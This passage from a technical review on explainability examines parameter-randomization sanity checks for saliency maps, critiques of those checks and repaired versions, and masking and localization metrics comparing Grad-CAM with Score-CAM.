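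Several later CAM papers repeat the parameter randomization test on their own maps. In *Abs-CAM*, Zeng (2022) takes the absolute values of the gradients, then feeds the initial map back into the network to refine it. Zeng ran the test on VGG-16, randomizing layers both in a cascade and one at a time. The maps differed between layers, and Zeng concludes from this that the method passes and, in nearly the same words as Wang and colleagues, that its maps can reflect the quality of the model.

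Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023) tested SUNY, a method closer to Score-CAM. One version of it also masks the photo with activation maps and records the class probability, but it measures the effect of both removing and keeping a region. They ran a cascading randomization test on VGG-16 and show the result for one photo, for which the maps from both versions of SUNY changed considerably. They compared SUNY with Grad-CAM and Score-CAM in other experiments, but they report the randomization test only for SUNY.

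*XRelevanceCAM* reports a cascading randomisation test on ResNet-50 for microscope images of two brain tumours. Its maps deteriorated gradually, which the paper takes as proof that the method is valid. A gradual decline shows that the weights matter somewhere in the network, but not that the output layer matters, since activation maps that survive the randomisation would produce the same decline.

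Vision transformers have no convolutional activation maps, so researchers have tested other kinds of maps on them. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomized the linear layers in the attention modules of DeiT-small, a small vision transformer, from the top block down, and its pictures show the maps breaking up. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduced HiT, a transformer that produces its own saliency maps, and measured absolute rank and Pearson correlations between the maps before and after randomizing its layers. Similarity was low, and at the classification layer the rank correlation dropped more steeply than the Pearson correlation.

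The clearest failure comes from the cattle study, in which Valerio and Ticona also tested LeGrad, a method for transformers that uses the gradients of attention maps. When they randomized the last block, the LeGrad maps kept correlations of 0.938 to 0.958 with the originals, although the predicted class changed for 4 to 8 of the 12 images. Randomizing the whole network did change the maps, with correlations between −0.060 and 0.122, so LeGrad would have passed a test that used only full randomization. Valerio and Ticona chose the gradient-activation maps instead, because a map that doesn't depend on the block nearest the output doesn't explain the decision.

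The table lists the parameter and label tests. "Pictures" means that the verdict comes from looking at the maps.

| Study | Maps | Network | Randomization | Evidence | Reported verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | Grad-CAM | Inception v3, small convolutional networks | Top-down cascade, single layers, shuffled labels | Pictures and curves; SSIM stays high on Inception v3 | Pass |
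| Wang and colleagues | Score-CAM, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ | VGG-16 | Top-down cascade | Pictures, one figure | All pass |
| Valerio and Ticona | Grad-CAM; gradient times activation for transformers | Three convolutional networks, three vision transformers | Linear layer | Correlation 0.025 to 0.191 | Pass |
| Valerio and Ticona | The same | The same | Last block | Correlation −0.070 to 0.105 | Pass |
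| Valerio and Ticona | LeGrad | Three vision transformers | Last block | Correlation 0.938 to 0.958 | Fail |
| *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* | Grad-CAM | VGG-19, ResNet-50, MobileNet-V2 | Cascade over selected convolutional layers | Clear fall in SSIM | Pass |
| *Hidden Monotonicity* | LayerCAM | VGG-16 | Last three layers | Rank correlation 0.114 and 0.123; SSIM 0.475 and 0.417 | None given |
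| Zeng | Abs-CAM | VGG-16 | Cascade, single layers | Pictures | Pass |
| Xuan and colleagues | SUNY | VGG-16 | Top-down cascade | Pictures, one photo | Pass |
| *XRelevanceCAM* | XRelevanceCAM | ResNet-50 | Cascade | Pictures, two images | Pass |
| *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* | Its own attention maps | DeiT-small | Top-down cascade over attention layers | Pictures | Pass |
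| *Disentangling Visual Transformers* | HiT's built-in maps | HiT | Layer by layer | Low rank and Pearson correlations | Maps vary strongly |

Most of the passes come from researchers testing a method they had just proposed, often on one or two images. Such a test would detect a method that ignored the weights entirely. But a paper whose new method failed would be less likely to be published, so a long list of passes is weaker evidence than it seems. *Hidden Monotonicity* is an exception, since it reports that its own method, SplitLRP, is insensitive to the last three layers.

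Only one row includes Score-CAM. A limited search found no independent similarity score for it under either randomization test, on convolutional networks or vision transformers. One may exist, but much less evidence currently supports Score-CAM's reported pass than Grad-CAM's.

Filling part of this gap would take little computation. When only the output layer of a ResNet-50 is random, the masked images stay the same, and so do the 2,048 channel averages that the network computes for each of them. A tester can store these averages, which take up about 17 megabytes per photo at standard precision, and apply any number of random output layers to them. Each new seed then requires a matrix multiplication instead of another 2,048 passes through the network.

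## How the tests mislead, and the repaired versions

An independent similarity score for Score-CAM would be useful, but it would need careful interpretation. A saliency method can pass or fail the parameter randomization test because of how the tester scales the maps, how noisy the maps are, or which network and images the tester chose. Critics have pointed out these problems since 2018, and some have proposed repairs.

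### Lost signs and scales

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* that networks with random weights produce explanations similar to those of trained networks, both visually and by rank correlation. This workshop paper preceded their main study of sanity checks and compared only the absolute values of the scores.

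*A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a reply to the workshop paper, traced the result for Integrated Gradients to this choice and one other. Sundararajan and Taly had a stake in the outcome, since they had proposed the method with Yan a year earlier, but their argument is easy to check. The other choice was to include the black background of the MNIST images, where Integrated Gradients with a black baseline is always zero. As in the earlier example of gradient times input, these shared zeros raise the correlation. Even when only half the entries are shared zeros, two random lists of positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8.

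They therefore repeated the comparison on 50 MNIST images using only the pixels that aren't black. The correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was random, then levelled off at about 0.4 because of the multiplication by the image. When they multiplied the same images by random vectors, the average correlation was 0.424, so a score of about 0.4 in this setup means a complete change. When they kept the signs, the ordinary correlation over all pixels fell to 0.0.

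When only the head is randomized, a CAM map still combines the same activation maps. Its similarity to the original map may therefore also not fall to zero, even if the new weights on those activation maps are unrelated to the old ones, especially for Score-CAM.

The heatmaps had the same problem as the correlations. The scores for parts of a handwritten 8 flipped from positive to negative as the network became more random, and a heatmap of absolute values hides this. Stretching each heatmap to the full range of brightness also hides how strong the scores are. The sum of the Integrated Gradients scores approached zero under randomization, yet the stretched heatmaps stayed as bright as before.

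Adebayo and colleagues addressed these objections in the main study by reporting signed and absolute correlations separately. Sundararajan and Taly say they have shown only that the workshop paper didn't show the method to be untrustworthy, not that the method is trustworthy. They also concede that people look at the pictures, not the numbers.

Another remedy is to drop the multiplication by the input. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* did this for Integrated Gradients on an Inception network, which roughly halved the SSIM between the trained and randomized networks' maps. The paper recommends looking at maps with and without the multiplier, but those without it do not satisfy completeness.

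Binder and colleagues object to the way the 2018 study scaled its maps, which was to divide by the largest absolute score. A maximum depends on a single pixel and varies a lot from one map to the next. They divide by the root mean square instead:

$$\tilde M_p = \frac{M_p}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{q} M_q^2}}$$

Here $M_p$ is the score of pixel $p$ and $n$ is the number of pixels. The formula uses every pixel and keeps zero at zero, but it still discards the map's overall strength, so it repairs only part of the problem.

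### Noisy maps get the best scores

The scaling problem is fairly easy to avoid. Noise is harder to deal with, because it biases the similarity scores themselves. Binder and colleagues prove this for SSIM in their Theorem 1. Take the same window in two maps, hold the average score in each window fixed, and assume that the covariance isn't negative. The expected size of the SSIM is then smallest when the covariance is zero, and that smallest value is at most

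$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within the two windows. The proof is short. The brightness part of SSIM can't exceed 1, and setting the covariance to zero in the other part leaves the bound.

For maps with values from 0 to 1, $C_2$ is usually 0.0009. If both variances are 0.05, the bound is $0.0009/0.1009$, or about 0.009. A method that produced unrelated noise for each network would therefore get an almost perfect result.

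A smooth map can't score nearly that low. In the earlier example of a Grad-CAM map on Inception v3, the variance within a window was about 0.00036. With the same $C_2$, the formula gives an SSIM of $0.0009/0.00162$, or about 0.56. Two smooth maps that are equally bright but otherwise unrelated could have an SSIM 60 times higher than two noisy ones.

Choosing another similarity score doesn't solve this. The proof also applies to Spearman correlation and to the mean squared difference between maps scaled by their root mean square. Spearman correlation is also lowest for unrelated maps if one rules out negative values, and the mean squared difference can reach 2 for uncorrelated maps with averages near zero. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2, as one would expect if their maps were mostly noise.

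A low similarity score alone thus doesn't show whether the new weights or noise in the maps caused it. This matters most in comparisons between a CAM method and a pixel-level gradient. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps are both coarse and smooth, so noise gives neither method much advantage over the other.

Cosine similarity has the opposite bias. *qZACH-ViT* tested RISE, a relative of Score-CAM that adds up random masks weighted by the class score of the masked image. After full randomization, the RISE maps still had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the originals, although the ranking of the patches had deteriorated.

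Binder and colleagues started from a conflict between occlusion tests and randomization tests. They ran an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photos with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. For each photo, they took the 30 regions with the highest saliency scores, replaced them one after another with patches from a blurred copy, and recorded how far the class probability fell. If the map marks what the network relies on, the probability should fall quickly. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on this test. But under top-down randomization, Guided Backpropagation does badly compared with those three methods.

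They attribute the conflict to noise in the gradient maps and to activations that survive when only the upper layers are random. Both probably contribute. But the occlusion result doesn't show that Guided Backpropagation is reliable. Blurring removes fine detail, and Guided Backpropagation highlights outlines, so it may simply pick the patches where blurring does the most damage. The published comparison doesn't include an edge detector, which would have been a useful baseline. Sixt and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation maps hardly change with the class, and that finding still stands. A map can highlight the object, and so do well in an occlusion test, without showing why the network chose one class over another.

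Several members of the group had helped develop LRP, some versions of which fail the randomization test. That is a reason to want others to repeat the occlusion comparison, though not to doubt the theorem, which anyone can verify. The group acknowledges that occlusion is imperfect too, since it produces implausible images and the result depends on how one alters them.

### When the network or the task decides

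Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that standard datasets can make a good saliency method look bad. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should rely on the digit, and a random network that responds to its input at all will respond to the digit too. Faithful maps of the two networks might then look alike, and the tester would blame the saliency method. ImageNet photos can cause the same problem, since many show one object in the middle of the frame.

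They put this in causal terms. The task $T$ determines which images $X$ the tester uses and what the trained model $M$ has learned, and the map $S$ depends on both the image and the model. This creates a second path from the model to the map, running back through the task and then through the image. They conclude that the task confounds the test, and that one should average the effect over tasks:

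$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

$M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is the random network. The 2018 study corresponds to using natural tasks only.

To show that the answer can change, they designed tasks for which they knew what a correct map should highlight:

- They deleted the bottom half of MNIST digits with probability one half and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. On intact digits, the Guided Backpropagation maps of this network clearly differed from those of a random network.
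- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to MNIST images. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% test accuracy. The maps highlighted whichever object decided the label.
- They paired small ImageNet pictures, one from each of two groups of five classes, with the label coming only from the first group. A ResNet-18 that they fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. For an espresso next to another picture, its maps highlighted only the espresso, while those of a random network and of the network before fine-tuning highlighted both pictures.

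The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both did well on the added-shape and paired-picture tasks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the sanity check gives no reason to prefer one over the other and may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

The experiments are more convincing than the causal argument. In the argument's causal graph, the second path runs through the image, so Adebayo and colleagues already blocked it by holding the image fixed. The effect of randomization still varies in size between tasks, which limits how far a verdict generalizes but isn't confounding. The formula also requires someone to decide how likely each task is, and a tester can make the average effect large by including enough artificial tasks.

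The experiments show that Guided Backpropagation depends on the weights somewhere in the network. They don't show that it depends on the last layer, since the networks they compare differ in more than their last layers. Sixt and colleagues' result for the last layer is therefore compatible with all three experiments. Yona and Greenfeld also judge the maps by eye and give no similarity scores.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) found that the choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. The researchers used 15 images to test Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and the SmoothGrad versions of both on three object detectors, which draw boxes around objects as well as naming them. They graded each combination on six visual features, such as whether the random network's map looked like the output of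 an edge detector. Each feature added or subtracted a point, and a bonus point brought the maximum score to 7.

| Detector | Guided Backpropagation, with and without SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients, with and without SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

One cause is that Guided Backpropagation is identical to the plain gradient on EfficientDet-D0, because the two methods differ only at ReLUs and that model has none. Guided Backpropagation's score of 7 there is therefore the plain gradient's score. On Faster R-CNN, the random network's maps had a checkerboard pattern, which raised the SSIM even when the pattern had shifted across the image.

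The grading also has problems. It deducts a point if the random network's map highlights only the object of interest, although a faithful map might do the same. The researchers also say at one point that all the methods pass, while their captions describe Faster R-CNN as failing. Still, the ReLU example is enough to show that a verdict on one architecture may not carry over to another.

*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* makes a similar claim about text. It compared Integrated Gradients on photos and on film reviews, which a BERT language model judged as positive or not. For the text model, the maps became dissimilar after randomization even with the input multiplier. The paper explains this by noting that the model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and summing the scores over that list lets positive and negative values cancel.

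However, part of the contrast between photos and text comes from the similarity score, because the main comparison uses SSIM for photos and cosine similarity for text. Once the last layer was random, the Spearman correlation between the photo maps and the originals dropped to about zero, much like the similarity of the text maps.

Grad-CAM results vary in the same way. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease classification, ran a top-down cascade on 40 images from four apple classes. The rank correlation between the new Grad-CAM maps and the originals was 0.39 after randomizing only the classifier and 0.18 after randomizing the whole network. In Valerio and Ticona's cattle study, randomizing the linear layer reduced the correlation to 0.19 or less. If the 0.39 comes from a single random classifier, it could be partly luck, because there were only four classes.

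SmoothGrad kept a correlation of 0.75 after the first step and 0.81 after the second, and *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails. This fits the noise argument, because SmoothGrad averages away the noise that gives plain gradients their low similarity scores.

### Two repaired tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two modified versions of the parameter randomization test. Both are available in Quantus, where the original is abbreviated MPRT.

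The smoothed test (sMPRT) removes noise from the maps before comparing them. It applies SmoothGrad's averaging to both networks' maps, using the same $N$ noisy copies of the image:

$$q_{\text{smoothed}}=\rho\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i,\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat e_i\Big)$$

Here $e_i$ is the trained network's map for copy $i$, $\hat e_i$ is the randomized network's map for the same copy, and $\rho$ is a similarity score such as SSIM. Low values are still good. Hedström and colleagues recommend $N=50$, because the results changed little beyond that.

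As expected from the noise argument, the SSIM of gradient-based maps rose strongly, while that of Guided Backpropagation and one version of LRP barely changed. But the gap between the best and worst methods only narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Removing noise this way closed about a tenth of the gap, so most of the difference between methods has other causes.

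The smoothed test is slow for Score-CAM. At the speed that *Relevance CAM* reports, 50 copies would take about 14 minutes for one image and one network. The test also evaluates an averaged map that the user will never see. Hedström and colleagues raise this concern themselves, since noise may be a real property of a method.

The entropy test (eMPRT) doesn't compare maps pixel by pixel at all. It sorts the scores in a map into $B$ bins and calculates the entropy of the resulting histogram, then asks how much the entropy rises when the whole network is random:

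$$q_{\text{entropy}}=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},\qquad \xi(e)=-\sum_{b=1}^{B}p_b\log p_b$$

where $p_b$ is the share of scores in bin $b$. Hedström and colleagues use 100 bins. The reasoning is that a random network's output is less certain, so a faithful map of it should be less informative and its scores more evenly spread. A high value is good here. The test needs only two maps per image and has no layer order to choose. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses it, together with the class-switch check, to evaluate explanations of remote-sensing classifiers.

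To find out whether the new tests are more reliable, Hedström and colleagues disturbed the images and the network weights, sometimes slightly and sometimes severely. A reliable test should give similar scores and rankings after a slight disturbance and different ones after a severe disturbance. Their reliability score averages four such criteria and runs from 0 to 1. They calculated it for four groups of saliency methods in each setting, and the table shows the average over the groups.

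| Dataset and network | Entropy test | Smoothed test | Original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The original test did not rank first in any of the 16 combinations of setting and group, but the only large improvement over it was on MNIST. Two of the four groups included Grad-CAM. For those groups on ImageNet, the entropy test scored lower than the original in three of four cases, though by less than one standard deviation. The reliability score measures only consistency, so a perfectly consistent test can still reward the wrong maps.

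The entropy test changed the rankings a good deal. It placed Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 order. It also ranked a map of random noise lower than the original test did, which is an improvement. But in some settings, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and one version of LRP ranked slightly below the random map.

The outputs of all ten methods changed to some degree under randomization, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all ten pass the yes-or-no test. The methods included Grad-CAM but not Score-CAM.

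All the methods passed partly because the layers were randomized from the bottom up, an order in which even Guided Backpropagation looks sensitive to the weights. *P-TAME* (2025) used the same order to test its own maps on a ResNet-50 and reported a pass because SSIM dropped immediately. An immediate drop in this order is weaker evidence than a drop after randomizing only the output layer.

### Entropy and smooth maps

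The entropy test is unfair to CAM maps, so Grad-CAM's score falling below a random map's is less damning than it sounds. The test uses a histogram, which records how many pixels have each score but not where they are. The toy network's Grad-CAM map was $(2.125, 0.25, 0, 0.25)$. If randomization moved the peak to cell 3, giving $(0, 0.25, 2.125, 0.25)$, the histogram would be identical and the entropy score would be 0, even though the map would highlight a different part of the image.

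The two heads from the earlier example are equally random, but Grad-CAM does well with one and badly with the other. The trained map has an entropy of 1.04. The first head gave $(0, 0.125, 1.625, 0.25)$, which has an entropy of 1.39 and a score of 0.33. The same head with its signs flipped gave $(0.875, 0, 0, 0)$, which has an entropy of 0.56 and a score of −0.46. The second score is lower because Grad-CAM's ReLU set more cells to zero. A blank map, like those Valerio and Ticona got from EfficientNetV2-M, has zero entropy and gets the lowest possible score, −1.

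The score also depends on the starting entropy. With 100 bins, the maximum entropy is about 4.6, so the highest possible score is 1.3 for a trained map with an entropy of 2, but only 0.15 for one with an entropy of 4. Upsampling a coarse grid produces many intermediate values, whatever the network has learned, which leaves less room for entropy to rise. Score-CAM maps may have even less room than Grad-CAM maps, because they usually have fewer cells at exactly zero.

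The random map in the comparison has almost the same entropy on every draw, so its entropy score should be close to 0 by construction. If Grad-CAM falls slightly below that, its scores have become a little less evenly spread under randomization, but this doesn't mean that Grad-CAM explains the network less well than noise does.

*How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) ran all three tests on Grad-CAM with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-t, and all the values were zero or very small. The paper attributes this to the noise problem and concludes that the tests don't suit Grad-CAM, but noise is an unlikely cause because Grad-CAM's maps are so smooth. On the original and smoothed tests, a value near zero indicates that the map changed almost completely, which is a clear pass unless blank maps produced it, but on the entropy test it indicates that the map's complexity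 stayed the same. The paper treats low values as good on all three tests, although Hedström and colleagues define the entropy test so that higher values are better.

Binder and colleagues also suggest two refinements that avoid the histogram. One measures change only on image features that the unrandomized layers respond to, and the other leaves out the part of a map that comes through skip connections. They admit that such refinements are hard to define formally or have to be tailored to each architecture.

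*Playing the network backward* compares the calculations behind two saliency maps instead of the maps themselves. It treats the backward pass as a probability distribution over paths from the output to the input, then measures the Hellinger distance between the trained and randomized networks' distributions. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they share no paths. Under cascading randomization, it separated trained from random networks even where the heatmaps looked alike.

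That result helps to diagnose why a map stays the same, but it doesn't fix the map. Someone who sees only the heatmap can't see a difference that was lost before the heatmap was produced. The framework covers gradients and a family of LRP rules, so it doesn't apply to Score-CAM, which has no backward pass.

### Rejecting without ranking

None of these critics disputes the principle behind the test. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a method whose maps don't depend on the model is useless for debugging. Binder and colleagues accept the similarity score as a yes-or-no test and object only to using it to choose between methods that pass. Adebayo and colleagues' strongest conclusion is that methods that fail are unfit for any task that requires faithfulness to the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the checks necessary but insufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* uses the parameter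 test only as a complementary diagnostic because of the problems Binder and colleagues found.

The remaining disagreement is about how much evidence is needed to reject a saliency method. Given Yona and Greenfeld's experiments, one unchanged map of a centred digit isn't enough. The evidence is much stronger if maps stay the same when the output layer is randomized with several seeds, in tests that keep the attributions' signs and use photos containing more than one object. If Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps both change under those conditions, a correlation with the original map of 0.1 for one method and 0.4 for the other is no reason to prefer the first.

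## How to choose between methods that both pass

Sanity checks can only rule a method out, so choosing between Grad-CAM and Score-CAM requires tests that measure how good their maps are. Masking tests hide parts of the image and record how the class score changes. Localization tests compare the map with a box around the object. Known-answer tests use a network or task for which the tester knows which parts of the image matter. Score-CAM often does better on masking and localization, but flaws in both kinds of test may favour it.

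### Masking tests

Average drop and average increase come from the same experiment. One multiplies the image by its saliency map, so that only the highlighted regions stay visible, and runs the network again. If the class probability on image $i$ is $y_i$ for the full image and $o_i$ for the masked one, then over $N$ images

$$\text{drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_i \frac{\max(0,\,y_i-o_i)}{y_i}, \qquad \text{increase} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[o_i > y_i]$$

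A lower average drop and a higher average increase are better. Suppose the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6 on one image and rises from 0.5 to 0.7 on another. The drop is 25% on the first image and counts as zero on the second, so the average drop is 12.5%. The average increase is 50% because the probability rose on one of the two images.

Deletion removes pixels in order of saliency, highest first, and records the class probability after each step. The score is the area under the probability curve. A good map gives a small area, because removing the most important pixels early makes the probability drop quickly. Insertion adds pixels in the same order to a blank or blurred image, so a larger area is better.

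Average drop and insertion test whether the highlighted region is enough for the prediction, while deletion tests whether the prediction depends on it. If a network can recognize a dog from either its head or its body, a map of the head alone will score well on insertion but badly on deletion.

Wang and colleagues ran all of these tests on VGG-16 when they introduced Score-CAM. They also measured box energy, the share of the map's total score that falls inside the object's bounding box.

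| Test | Images | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 2,000 | 47.8% | 31.5% | lower |
| Average increase | 2,000 | 19.6% | 30.6% | higher |
| Insertion | 2,000 | 0.357 | 0.386 | higher |
| Deletion | 2,000 | 0.089 | 0.077 | lower |
| Box energy | 500 | 48.1% | 63.7% | higher |

Score-CAM did best on every test, but the margins on insertion and deletion were small, and the paper doesn't report how much the scores varied between images. The researchers who proposed Score-CAM also ran the tests themselves, on a single network.

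### Later comparisons

Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026), in *DD-CAM*, compared Grad-CAM and Score-CAM on 2,000 ImageNet photos and eight networks. They were promoting a third method, which looks for a small set of channels that preserves the prediction, so they had no stake in which of the two came out ahead. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, used all 50,000 ImageNet validation photos and six networks.

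Both studies also report complexity, which is in effect the average value of a map scaled to run from 0 to 1. Complexity is high when a map highlights much of the image. Each table cell gives the Grad-CAM value first and the Score-CAM value second, in percent.

| Study | Networks | Average drop | Average increase | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khadka and colleagues | ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0, Inception v3 | 15.3 / 16.5 | 42.0 / 43.7 | 25.2 / 23.0 |
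| Khadka and colleagues | VGG-11, VGG-16, VGG-19 | 19.1 / 16.8 | 27.9 / 25.6 | 25.7 / 23.8 |
| Khadka and colleagues | Two vision transformers | 78.5 / 15.3 | 9.3 / 22.5 | 23.0 / 28.8 |
| Poppi and colleagues | VGG-16 | 66.4 / 26.1 | 5.9 / 24.8 | 15.7 / 20.3 |
| Poppi and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 33.0 / 8.6 | 24.3 / 46.0 | 22.2 / 42.1 |
| Poppi and colleagues | ResNeXt-50 | 28.1 / 7.2 | 29.4 / 45.7 | 25.6 / 46.9 |

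Poppi and colleagues found a large lead for Score-CAM on every convolutional network they tested, while Khadka and colleagues found the two methods nearly tied on such networks. The overall brightness of the maps may explain part of this disagreement, because a brighter map leaves more of the photo visible. In Poppi and colleagues' study, Score-CAM's maps on ResNet-50 were almost twice as bright as Grad-CAM's. In Khadka and colleagues' study, the two methods' maps were about equally bright, and Score-CAM's lead mostly disappeared. Versions of Score-CAM with nearly equal channel weights would produce maps as bright as those in the first study, so the results could differ because the studies used different software.

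Size can't be the whole explanation. On VGG-16, Poppi and colleagues found a 40-point gap between maps of fairly similar brightness. Wang and colleagues partly controlled for size by muting half the pixels for every method, and Score-CAM still led by 16 points.

The newer study's results include an unintended check on their precision. XGrad-CAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradient at each cell by the activation there. On networks that end in average pooling and one linear layer, the two methods should produce identical maps. Khadka and colleagues report the same complexity for both, but an average increase of 42.0% for Grad-CAM and 37.4% for XGrad-CAM. That 4.6-point gap should be zero, and it is larger than Score-CAM's 1.7-point lead on the same networks.

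The difference on vision transformers is much too large to be noise. Grad-CAM's average drop there was 78.5%, and the other gradient-based variants did no better. Valerio and Ticona found that a close counterpart of Grad-CAM passed the randomization tests on transformers, so a method of this kind may pass those tests and still do badly on masking. The two results come from different networks and layers, though, and the choice of layer could matter a lot in a transformer.

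Scores from different papers can't be compared directly. Grad-CAM's average drop on VGG networks is 19.1%, 47.8% or 66.4%, depending on the study. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers on CAM methods and concluded that studies still use different protocols to evaluate faithfulness, localization and computational requirements. A comparison is informative only within one study that uses the same images and code.

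### How masking tests mislead

Showing more of the image rarely lowers the class probability, so maps that highlight everything score well on average drop. Poppi and colleagues showed this with Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except the top-left pixel, which is 0. On VGG-16, it had an average drop of 0.15% and an average increase of 45.51%, far better than Grad-CAM or Score-CAM, although it contains no information about the network.

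On VGG-16, Fake-CAM also beat Grad-CAM on insertion, scoring 35.70 out of 100 to Grad-CAM's 19.56, while Score-CAM scored 47.00. Fake-CAM did worst of the three on deletion, where lower is better, with an area of 32.87 compared with 11.12 for Grad-CAM and 9.52 for Score-CAM.

To penalize such maps, Poppi and colleagues proposed ADCC, which combines average drop with complexity and coherency. Coherency measures the correlation between the original map and a new map of the masked image, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With all three as fractions,

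$$\text{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

Fake-CAM's complexity is almost 1, so its ADCC is close to zero. ADCC also changes the ranking of the real methods. Score-CAM still leads on VGG-16, by 81.66 to 53.52, but Grad-CAM leads on ResNeXt-50, by 76.09 to 75.38. Grad-CAM's average drop there is four times Score-CAM's, but its maps are much more compact.

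A slightly different fake map also scores well on ADCC. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) used a map with 0.5 at every pixel except one 0 and one 1. The map is the same for every input, so its coherency is 1, and its complexity is 0.5. If fading the photo by half lowers the model's confidence by 10%, ADCC is 0.73, close to Grad-CAM's score on ResNet-50. On 1,000 ImageNet photos, this map scored about as well as real CAM methods on both average drop and ADCC.

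They found that ROAD, short for Remove and Debias, resisted these fakes. ROAD removes a fraction $k$ of the pixels twice, once starting with the least important pixels and once with the most important, and blends each gap into its surroundings:

$$\text{ROAD} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\Big(f^c(X_{\text{least},k})-f^c(X_{\text{most},k})\Big)$$

With $K = \{0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8\}$, a map with no useful order gets a ROAD score near zero, because both removals do similar damage. But ROAD depends only on the order of the pixels. Taking the eighth root of every pixel's score in a Grad-CAM++ map spreads the highlight over much more of the picture but leaves ROAD at 0.71.

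*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* points out that a fall in the score could also come from the noise that the removal adds, rather than from losing important features. The fill colour also matters. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Grad-CAM and an attention-based method did best on deletion for breast MRI, but which ranked first depended on how the researchers replaced the missing regions.

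A random control makes the scores easier to interpret. *AgroVisNet* (2026) ran insertion on 200 photos of plant leaves. Grad-CAM scored 0.932 and Grad-CAM++ scored 0.925, only slightly above the 0.902 from adding pixels in random order. The leaf fills most of each photo, so almost any pixels help.

### Does masking favour Score-CAM?

Score-CAM may have a built-in advantage on average drop, because it gives the most weight to channels whose masks preserve the class score, and average drop rewards finished maps that do the same. It may have some of this advantage on insertion too, which also measures how much of the score a region can produce by itself.

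If this advantage matters, Score-CAM's lead should shrink when the test removes the highlighted region instead of keeping it. The evidence is mixed. Khadka and colleagues masked the highlighted regions and measured the fall in confidence, where a larger fall is better. Grad-CAM led by 38.2% to 35.6% on the networks with a linear head, and Score-CAM led by 52.2% to 51.2% on the VGG networks. Score-CAM kept a clear lead on transformers, at 20.3% to 11.5%. In Poppi and colleagues' results, Score-CAM had better deletion scores than Grad-CAM on all six networks.

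Opti-CAM is a more direct example of how a map can improve on average drop while getting worse at showing what the network used. It searches for the channel weights that maximize the class score of the masked image, which is close to optimizing average drop itself. In a test where part of the image could not affect the network, Opti-CAM put more of its highlight on that part than either Grad-CAM or Score-CAM did.

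### Localization

Box energy adds up the saliency scores inside the object's bounding box and divides by the total:

$$\text{box energy} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in \text{box}} L^c_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)} L^c_{ij}}$$

A uniform map scores the share of the image that the box covers, so large objects make the test easy. Wang and colleagues excluded photos in which the object filled more than half the frame or had more than one box. The plain gradient still scored 41.3%, so Grad-CAM's 48.1% looks modest and Score-CAM's 63.7% more impressive.

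But much of this result could come from the activation maps, since even their unweighted sum can locate objects fairly well. Reporting that sum's box energy next to Score-CAM's would show how much the class weights add.

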